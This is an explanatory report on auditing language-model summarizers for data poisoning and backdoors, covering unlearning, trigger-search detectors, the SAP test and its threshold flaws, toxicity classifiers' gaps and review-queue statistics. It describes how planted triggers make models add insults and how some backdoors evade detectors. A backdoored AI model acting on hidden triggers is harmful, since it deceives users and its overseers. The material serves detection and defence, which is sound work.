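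The two studies may have reached different results because their tests differed. Pawelczyk and colleagues limited each method to 10% of the computation used in the original training, while Thota and Nilizadeh's gradient ascent took 78% as long as retraining. Another difference is that the targeted attack on GPT-2 used a trigger and changed a one-word judgment instead of a summary. But the result is a good reason to test a repaired model again, even if the developer knew exactly which examples to unlearn.

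Pawelczyk and colleagues also investigated why unlearning fails. In experiments with simple models, poisoned examples moved the parameters further than randomly chosen clean examples did, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the changes that clean data produces. Further training on clean data therefore did little to undo the shift. This may help explain why planted behavior can survive a user's own fine-tuning.

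A developer who has only the model can't make it unlearn specific examples, but may be able to repair it in other ways. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites tests of targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training to make it resist unwanted behavior. In those tests, the method improved backdoor removal even when the defender didn't know the trigger.

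### Testing a finished model with small edits

Thota and Nilizadeh's other method needs only the finished model. The tester makes small changes to the lead sentences of each test document, such as typos, synonyms, look-alike letters from other alphabets or a new sentence order. The tester then measures how often the model leaves the lead sentences out of its summary. The score is called Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations (SAP):

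SAP = (a − c) / c

Here c is the share of lead sentences the model leaves out before the document is edited, and a is the share it leaves out afterward. If a model leaves out 20% before and 80% after, its SAP is 3. Poisoned models should score higher if they depend more on a document's opening, as the researchers suggest.

Clean models averaged 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Poisoned models averaged 8.2 to 10.9, depending on the attack and the poisoning rate. A threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups without error. Of two other methods that don't rely on triggers, one detected 70–82% of the poisoned models and the other detected 55–68%.

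The formula makes these scores hard to interpret because the maximum SAP depends on c. Since a can't exceed 100%, SAP can't exceed (1 − c)/c. A score of 8.2 is possible only if c is below 10.9%, so the model must keep the lead sentences at least 89% of the time when nobody has edited them. Every poisoned model scored above 7.5, so c must have been below 11.8% for all of them.

The 2024 paper by Thota and Nilizadeh gives the figures needed to calculate SAP for unpoisoned models. In the table, a is the average over the study's eleven kinds of edits.

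| Unpoisoned model and dataset | c | a | SAP | Highest possible SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large, MultiNews | 12.6% | 80.9% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| T5-Small, MultiNews | 17.4% | 77.6% | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Pegasus-Large, MultiNews | 17.3% | 77.8% | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| BART-Large, Multi-XScience | 26.8% | 80.9% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| T5-Small, Multi-XScience | 30.8% | 78.0% | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Pegasus-Large, Multi-XScience | 28.5% | 80.2% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
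| Gemini 1.0 Pro, MultiNews | 5.1% | 37.0% | 6.3 | 18.7 |

The first six scores average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. These figures match those the 2026 paper reports for its clean models, so this calculation probably follows the researchers' own. None of the six scores could have reached 7.5, even if the edits had made the model drop the lead sentences every time. A poisoned version could exceed 7.5 only by keeping the lead in unedited documents more reliably than the clean version did. For T5-Small on Multi-XScience, c would have to fall from 30.8% to below 11.8%.

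That change is plausible, because poisoned summarizers copy more from their sources. But it means a high SAP doesn't necessarily show greater sensitivity to edits. Two models that both leave out the lead 80% of the time after editing would score 3.0 and 8.2 if c were 20% for one and 8.7% for the other. The second model would score higher only because it follows the lead more closely before the edits.

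The same problem could make a clean model look suspicious. Gemini, a commercial chatbot that the researchers did not poison, scored higher than BART-Large on MultiNews, although the edits disrupted Gemini far less. A summarizer trained on clean news articles that put the main facts first might also keep the lead nearly every time and score above the threshold. A better test would include clean models that keep the lead this often and report a and c separately.

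The paper also doesn't explain why its results use a different threshold from the one it states. The stated rule flags a model at two standard deviations above the clean average, which gives 6.0, but the results use three, which gives 7.5. Both thresholds fall below the poisoned models' averages, but the paper puts the 95th percentile of clean scores at about 6.0, so the stated rule would wrongly flag about one clean model in twenty. It would also flag Gemini on MultiNews. If the researchers chose 7.5 after seeing the scores, their perfect result probably overstates how well the method would work on new models.

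SAP did work in the harder tests. Models scored an average of 8.1 when the researchers spread the poison across influence levels and 9.3 when they combined all four attack aims. But a developer couldn't tell from a high score whether a model had learned to insult people, reverse the news or merely copy the first paragraph. SAP is also unlikely to detect a backdoor, since a backdoored model should treat ordinary test documents normally.

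### Trying out suspected triggers

The researchers who introduced model spinning also proposed a test for it. The tester inserts each name on a list of suspects into the same documents and uses embeddings to measure how much the summaries change in meaning on average. A name is suspicious if the change is unusually large:

(x − M) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

x is the average change for one name and M is the median over all the names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance from that median. One extreme name barely affects a median, so the trigger can't hide itself by inflating the average.

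The researchers tried 40 company names on three spun models with different planted aims. The test identified the models as spun and found the trigger, "Twitter". "Facebook" also scored high on a spun model, probably because the two names have similar meanings. This is a practical test for toxic summaries because the tester doesn't need access to the model's parameters or knowledge of what the attacker wanted.

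Its main weakness is that the trigger, or something close to it, has to be on the list. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If the changes for harmless names followed a normal distribution, about one name in 80 would exceed the threshold by chance, or around 12 in a list of 1,000. A developer could read the summaries for those names, since an insult would be much easier to recognize than an unusual distance.

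### Detectors that search for an unknown trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that tries to find triggers without a list. It relies partly on models' tendency to memorize poisoned examples. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model repeat fragments of its training data. The scanner then tests phrases that recur in those fragments as possible triggers.

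When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model tends to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt and to produce much more predictable output. The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because partial or misspelled versions often work too.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs a model's parameter files, so a customer who can only send requests to a commercial model can't use it.

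Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to find, which is a serious limitation for toxic summaries. If a backdoor always adds the same ten-word insult and the model gives each word a probability of 0.99, the whole insult has a probability of about 0.90, which is easy to notice. If the model varies the wording and gives each word a probability of 0.3, a particular ten-word insult has a probability of about six in a million. The rest of the summary also varies with the article.

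*BackFlush* (2026) includes fixed hateful sentences about Jews and Asians among its examples of planted outputs. According to the paper, an earlier detector called ConfGuard looks for unusually confident predictions, but this search becomes impractical when the vocabulary is large or one trigger has several planted outputs. Detectors that depend on confidence should therefore do better against a repeated slogan than against insults adapted to each article.

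Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, don't assume that the model memorized anything or that its output is fixed. They take a public model that they believe is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation should learn the suspect's normal behavior but not its hidden behavior. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and measure the mismatch:

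mismatch(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x))]

rₗ(x) and sₗ(x) are the imitation's and the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x. A large mismatch means that the suspect is doing something the imitation never learned. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also score high, so a tester can look through the top of the list for a common theme.

One of their test models, based on Qwen2.5-7B, answered openly racist prompts with sexist text. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by mismatch and scored how well the top ten matched the hidden behavior, where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.54, compared with 0.02 for a random order. The trigger prompts were about 10 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, while similar prompts that shouldn't set off the backdoor were only 0.5 above them.

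The researchers made the task somewhat easier by specifying a few groups related to the triggers when they built the prompt set, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. To use the method on a summarizer, a tester would need articles about many people and groups. The method still worked when an attacker trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's, because the attacker couldn't hide the mismatch without weakening the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues also found only weak signs of memorized poison in their own backdoored model, which suggests that Microsoft's scanner would miss some backdoors.

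Searching without any idea of the attacker's aim can produce many false alarms. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* points out that an ordinary instruction to answer in Spanish works much like a trigger, because a few words change everything that follows. A developer worried about toxic summaries can narrow the search to inputs that make the output hateful. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) takes this approach and looks for the words m that make the output most harmful:

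m\* = argmax over m of Maliciousness(output for m + prompt)

The result depends on how the developer measures maliciousness, since a toxicity classifier could miss a calmly worded stereotype. The method also puts every candidate at the start of the prompt, on the basis that position hardly matters. Position mattered a great deal in Jiang and colleagues' summarization tests, but the trigger worked best at the start, so this choice may do little harm.

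Auditors who know what the poison is meant to do may still fail to find the trigger if it is a topic or situation rather than a particular phrase. For example, a summarizer might insult a group only when the article is about immigration. Qin, Hua and colleagues gave their methods the planted behavior and tried to identify the meaning that triggered it, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. The methods succeeded on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

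## What an audit of generated text should check

An auditor can look for toxic sentences in a model's output without access to the training data or a theory about who might have poisoned it. The auditor has the model summarize many documents, scores every sentence for toxicity, compares suspicious sentences with the source and has people read what remains. Each step is easy, but the audit is hard because toxic sentences may be so rare that most of the summaries it flags are harmless.

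### Score every sentence

The auditor first splits each summary into sentences. A sentence such as "They caused it" is hard to check on its own. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), GPT-5.5 rewrote each news summary as a list of sentences that make sense separately, then labeled each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it or unverifiable. An annotator judged 204 of 206 rewritten sentences accurate. In a larger check of 880 sentences, the model's labels matched human labels 94% of the time. Two people who independently labeled 269 of those sentences agreed on 87%, so the model's mistakes may be no more common than disagreements between people.

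Weaker checkers do worse. In Zhang and colleagues' study of averaging bias, Llama 3.1 8B disagreed with a human annotator on up to 29% of sentences. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) tests a method that needs less compute and reports an AUC of 0.71 to 0.77 on summarization-style data. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad sentence above a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper recommends showing flagged sentences to a person, because a filter that deleted them automatically could remove true statements.

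The toxicity classifier should score the model's original wording, since a rewriting step might soften or drop an insult. It should also score every sentence, including those the support check skips. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), for example, sets aside sentences that contain no fact worth checking. A sentence that only expresses contempt for a group could fall into that category, and the support check would then not compare it with the source.

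The auditor should act on the worst sentence in each summary, because an average can hide one bad sentence. Using the two scores together can help the auditor decide what to do with that sentence.

| Toxicity classifier | Support check | What the sentence may be | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags it | Finds no support | An added insult | Send it to a person first |
| Flags it | Finds support | Hateful language from the source | Check that the summary attributes it to the right speaker |
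| Doesn't flag it | Finds no support | An ordinary error or a calmly worded stereotype | Read those that mention a group of people, and a sample of the rest |

### Compare the output with the source

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's paper on a translator for 200 languages, distinguishes toxicity the system adds from toxicity already in the source text. By its standard, a system should translate toxic text faithfully but add no toxicity of its own. The same standard suits summaries, except that a summary can also leave the toxic passage out.

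*Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023) describes an efficient check that scans the translation first and looks at the source only if the translation contains a toxic word. If the source is clean, the word counts as added. A native speaker confirmed that 231 of 232 flagged Catalan translations and 826 of 856 Spanish ones were toxic. In one example, an English speaker's description of herself as "stocky" became "stupid" in Spanish.

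This method skips any text whose source is already toxic. If an article quotes a slur and the summary adds an insult of its own, the auditor would miss the insult. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a more recent Meta paper, avoids this by measuring how much more toxic the output is than the source:

Δ = z(output) − z(source), where z = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the classifier's probability that a text is toxic. The researchers also subtract each language's average z to avoid many false alarms when the classifier scores a whole language too high. They flag a translation if Δ exceeds a threshold and p for the output is above 0.20. They set the threshold so that about 5% of harmless translations would exceed it.

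Suppose a source sentence quotes a slur and has a p of 0.90, and the summary's version has a p of 0.92. Δ is only 0.2, so the auditor can treat the slur as quoted. But if p rises from 0.02 in the source sentence to 0.90 in the summary's, Δ is 6.1. The second condition prevents alarms over harmless changes when p is very low. A rise in p from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a Δ of 2.3, but a sentence with a 1% probability of being toxic doesn't need to be flagged.

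An auditor needs to adapt this method for summaries, because the source is usually much longer than the output. An auditor who compares the summary with the most toxic sentence anywhere in the article could miss an insult in the summary because an unrelated slur appears in paragraph 20. It is safer to compare the flagged sentence with the passage that best supports it. Even then, Δ can't show whether the summary stated a politician's slur as fact instead of attributing it, so the support check has to cover who said what.

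The comparison also works only if the source is accurate. As *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity* points out, a checker won't flag a sentence that faithfully repeats a wrong passage. If the system searches the web, the reviewer should see the retrieved page next to the summary.

### How often unpoisoned systems add toxicity

An auditor who finds an insult needs to know how often ordinary models produce one. The largest measurements come from translation systems that nobody is known to have poisoned. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) translated 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages and searched the translations for words on toxicity lists. None of the English sentences contained a listed word. The share of translations containing one ranged from 0% to 5% by language and was below 1% in all but 13 languages. The researchers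 had removed languages with rates above 5% because they considered the word lists for those languages faulty, so the 5% maximum partly reflects that choice.

Native speakers then checked the flagged translations in several languages. They found no false alarms among 1,827 in Spanish and one among 898 in French, but 29 among 49 in Simplified Chinese and 427 among 1,192 in Western Persian. A base rate for one language can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same method.

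*Omnilingual MT* reports lower rates for 207 languages and four systems, three of them newer than the one tested in 2022. The researchers flagged 0.25% to 1.10% of translations into English and 0.04% to 0.07% of translations out of English. The source sentences were professionally written and harmless, and the paper warns that such text may rarely lead to added toxicity. The figures include any mistakes the classifier made.

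Summaries in the same language as the source should have a lower base rate of toxicity than translations, because much of the toxicity in translations comes from mistranslated words. In the 2022 paper's example, "gangly" became a Catalan insult. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, ordinary news summaries from a one-billion-parameter Llama model had an average toxicity of 0.00. With their usual sample of 250 articles, an average that rounds to 0.00 means at most one summary could have had the maximum score of 1. That is reassuring, but it can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000.

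The best baseline comes from running a trusted model on the same documents and scoring its output with the same classifier, which shows how many flags to expect without poisoning. If the trusted model's output gets 40 flags and the suspect model's gets 45, the difference could easily be chance. The auditor should still read all 45, because one of them might be an insult that no clean model would write.

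### Change one name or group at a time

Few ordinary documents contain a backdoor's trigger, so the auditor should also insert different names, places and groups into the same articles. Suppose a model adds an insult to half of its summaries of articles that contain a certain name. Summarizing five articles with that name gives a 97% chance of seeing at least one insult. An auditor could therefore test 1,000 names with 5,000 summaries, far fewer than it would take to find one rare name by random sampling. If the insult appears only a tenth of the time, each name needs 29 articles for a 95% chance.

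Meta's 2022 test used this design on a large scale. The researchers filled templates such as "I am a [group] parent" with nearly 600 descriptions of people. These sentences produced more added toxicity than a standard set of formal sentences did. Toxicity also varied with the type of description, which a single overall rate would have hidden: 1.5% of translations that mentioned sexual orientation were toxic, compared with 0.7% for gender and sex and 0.4% for ability.

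Paired inputs can also reveal slanted descriptions that no toxicity classifier would flag, such as those in Thota and Nilizadeh's bias attack. The auditor can have the model summarize the same article once about group A and once about group B, then ask a reader who doesn't know which group each summary describes to pick the harsher one. Suppose the reader finds a difference in 60 of 200 pairs, and group A gets the harsher description in 42 of those 60. If the model had no slant, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about three times in 1,000. But an auditor who compares hundreds of groups will find some splits like this by chance, so a suspicious result needs a second test on new articles.

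The swap must not change what an accurate summary would report. Replacing "women" with "men" in an article about pregnancy would make the article absurd. A famous name can also lead the model to add facts about that person from its training data. Summarizing the unaltered article several times shows how much the summaries vary even when no name is changed.

An audit should also test the same content in different dialects. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) found in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* that a small amount of poisoned data made Llama models significantly more toxic when the input was in African American English, but had little effect when it was in standard American English. The effect was stronger in the larger models. An auditor who tests only edited news prose could miss a problem that appears when the model summarizes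 interviews, customer messages or social media posts.

The classifier can distort this comparison. Ghimire (2025) reports in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, scored text in African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than text in standard American English, and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". If a summary keeps some of the speaker's wording, the classifier may score the dialects differently even when the model treats both alike. People who know the dialect should read a sample before anyone concludes that the model is at fault.

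### Check endings and unread outputs

The toxic training summaries in the poisoning experiments had insults at the end, so the auditor should record the last sentence's scores separately. The auditor must also score each generated summary in full. If the test software cuts summaries off at 100 words, or the classifier processes only the beginning of each one, the audit could miss every insult.

An unsupported ending is not by itself a sign of poisoning. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* reports that summaries from three of the four models tested became less faithful toward the end, while Mistral 7B showed no consistent decline. For Llama 3.1 8B on documents of 8,000 tokens, the average faithfulness score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of a long summary to 0.61 in the last. In the same paper, human-written summaries of news articles became less faithful around the middle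 but recovered by the end. A toxic ending would therefore stand out much more clearly than an unsupported one when compared with a clean model's summaries of the same length.

An auditor should sample from everything the system generated, including drafts that staff rejected, because a sample of only the summaries that people opened or complained about will miss those that never reached a reader. Random sampling favors the most common kinds of document, so the auditor should take extra samples from small categories, such as a rarely used language or a single customer's archive. In many systems, a toxicity classifier takes little enough compute to run on every stored summary, so only the slower checks and human review need sampling.

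### What toxicity classifiers miss

A new audit shouldn't rely on Perspective API, which closes at the end of December 2026. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and offers no help with moving to another service, according to the API's closure notice. Most of the likely replacements are guard models, and recent evaluations show large gaps in what they detect.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested several systems on short statements in eleven languages, written or checked by native speakers. Some statements demeaned a group without using slurs, profanity or explicit insults. Others were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to criticize it. The table gives results for an ordinary toxicity classifier and two guard models, Qwen3Guard 8B and PolyGuard.

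| Language | Implicit hate missed: classifier | Implicit hate missed: Qwen3Guard | Implicit hate missed: PolyGuard | Harmless text flagged: classifier | Harmless text flagged: Qwen3Guard | Harmless text flagged: PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42% | 9% | 1% | 52% | 26% | 61% |
| Spanish | 29% | 9% | 4% | 56% | 31% | 64% |
| German | 40% | 16% | 6% | 52% | 31% | 65% |
| Arabic | 52% | 63% | 16% | 44% | 29% | 69% |
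| Hindi in Latin script | 19% | 77% | 40% | 58% | 20% | 57% |

PolyGuard's low miss rate in Arabic is misleading because it also flagged 69% of the harmless statements. Its AUC was 0.59 in Arabic, only a little better than guessing, and 0.87 in English. Qwen3Guard made fewer false alarms but missed most of the implicit hate in Arabic and romanized Hindi. Both guard models therefore need a separate test in every language the audit covers.

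These figures are probably worse than an auditor would see on ordinary news. The researchers chose harmless statements that were hard to distinguish from hate, and most sentences in a summary are nothing like that. The guard models were also designed for a different task, judging requests to chatbots. The researchers are affiliated with a company that builds safety systems, although they didn't test its product. The results are still a fair warning for summaries of articles about prejudice, which often criticize or quote hate.

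Detection may work even less well in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that guard models scored highest in English and that those scores were a misleading guide to their performance in other languages. The classifier in *Omnilingual MT* covers 1,600 languages, but the researchers could evaluate it in only 30, where its AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97.

Slurs that a community has reclaimed cause a different kind of error. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight current systems and Perspective API on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. Agreement with these labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all the posts and was worst for language reclaimed in Black communities. The guard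 model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Better instructions helped only partly. When Chance and Chang added an instruction to the guard model ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was acceptable, its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model became more likely to miss real abuse. A summary of an interview with a rapper or a drag performer may contain reclaimed language, so it needs a human reader who knows the context.

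Using two guard models can expose some of these errors, because the models often disagree. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports agreement (kappa) of 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.30 to 0.34 between Llama Guard and either of them. The models disagree partly because their rules differ. On sentences that no ordinary word filter or hate filter had flagged, over two thirds of Llama Guard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned privacy or intellectual property. An auditor looking for insults should count only the categories for hate and harassment.

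Before the audit, the auditor can test the classifier by adding insults, both crude and calmly worded, to a few hundred accurate summaries in each language. The share of insults the classifier catches is a better guide to how it will perform in the audit than any published benchmark, because the test uses the same kind of text.

### How many summaries to check

If a share r of summaries contains an insult, the chance of seeing at least one in n random summaries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/r, or about 3,000 summaries if one in 1,000 is affected. This assumes the auditor recognizes every insult. A classifier that catches 90% of insults raises the number to about 3,300, and one that misses 63%, as Qwen3Guard did with implicit hate in Arabic, raises it to about 8,200.

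Finding no insults in 3,000 summaries suggests that the rate is below one in 1,000 for documents like those tested. It gives little information about names or subjects that the sample didn't include, so it doesn't rule out poisoning.

False alarms are the other problem. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences flags 4.9% of clean five-sentence summaries, because it has five chances to be wrong about each summary (1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049). If a system writes 100,000 of these summaries, 100 of which contain an insult, and the classifier catches 90% of those, it will flag 90 summaries that contain an insult and about 4,900 that don't.

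- It correctly flags 90 summaries.
- It wrongly flags about 4,900 of the 99,900 clean ones.
- Only 1.8% of the flagged summaries are truly bad, or about one in 55.

Flagging a sentence only when it fails both the toxicity check and the support check would greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the support check wrongly flags 10% of accurate sentences and catches 90% of insults, and its errors are independent of the toxicity classifier's. Together, the two checks would wrongly flag about 0.1% of clean sentences, or 0.5% of five-sentence summaries, and would catch 81% of insults. The table shows how the results vary with the frequency of insults.

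| Summaries with an insult | Random summaries needed for a 95% chance of including one | Flagged summaries that are truly bad, toxicity check only | Flagged summaries that are truly bad, both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 67% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 16% | 62% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.8% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.2% | 1.6% |

The assumption of independence is optimistic. A harsh but accurate paraphrase of a critic's opinion might wrongly fail both checks, so the real gain may be smaller. The second check also lets nine more of the 100 insults through. An auditor who must catch them could send reviewers the sentences that fail both checks first, then the other sentences flagged as toxic.

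No company should delete summaries or accuse anyone of poisoning based on a single flag, because few flags are correct. A person has to read them, which is practical only if there aren't too many. At 20 seconds each, the roughly 5,000 flags from the toxicity check alone would take about 28 hours to read, while the roughly 580 cases flagged by both checks would take just over three. Reviewers work faster if they see the flagged sentence next to the closest source passage instead of the whole summary and article.

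Reviewers who see 54 harmless summaries for each bad one may start to dismiss flagged summaries without reading them properly. If they missed a third of the insults the toxicity check flagged, the check and human review together would find only 60 of the original 100. The auditor can measure how often this happens by adding summaries with known insults to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

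### What to do after a hit

When a reviewer confirms an insult, the first job is to preserve the evidence, before anyone changes the system. The record should include:

- the exact input, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved pages
- the full output, before any filter altered it
- the version of the model and of any fine-tuning added to it
- the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words
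- the version, score and threshold of each classifier

Classifier versions matter because, as Hartmann and colleagues found with Perspective API, an update can change a text's score.

The auditor then runs the same input again. An insult that appears in only a tenth of runs may take 29 runs to reappear. A system that always picks the most likely next word will give the same answer each time, so the auditor should make small changes to the document instead. To help find which part of the system is responsible, the auditor can switch off web search, remove the developer's instructions and try the previous model version, one change at a time.

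The next test is to replace the names and groups in the document, then put the suspicious ones into other articles. Related names are worth testing too, because a backdoor may also respond to names similar to its trigger. False alarms are much less of a problem at this stage. If half of the summaries that mention a name contain an insult, about 95% of the toxicity classifier's flags on those summaries will be correct, compared with 1.8% in the random sample.

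If the insult keeps appearing with one name or subject, the auditor should search the training data for that name or subject, for similar insults and for hostile sentences at the end of summaries. An exact search may find nothing, because an attacker can plant the behavior without using the trigger in any poisoned example. Influence scores can help the auditor decide which training pairs to read first. If the auditor has only the finished model, a test such as SAP may add evidence of poisoning, but it can't identify the pairs responsible.

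Meanwhile, the company can search its stored summaries for the same name and withdraw any that contain insults. Blocking the offending word helps in an emergency but doesn't repair the model. In the 2023 translation experiments, blocking detected words cut the number of confirmed toxic Catalan translations from 231 to 21. Most of the remaining 21 contained the same insult, which the system kept producing because the ban covered only one way of building the word from tokens. A poisoned summarizer could also produce equally contemptuous text without the blocked word.

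After a repair, the auditor should repeat the tests that exposed the problem and then draw a new random sample. If one in 1,000 summaries originally contained a toxic sentence, 100 clean summaries would be very weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired model would produce the same result about 90% of the time.
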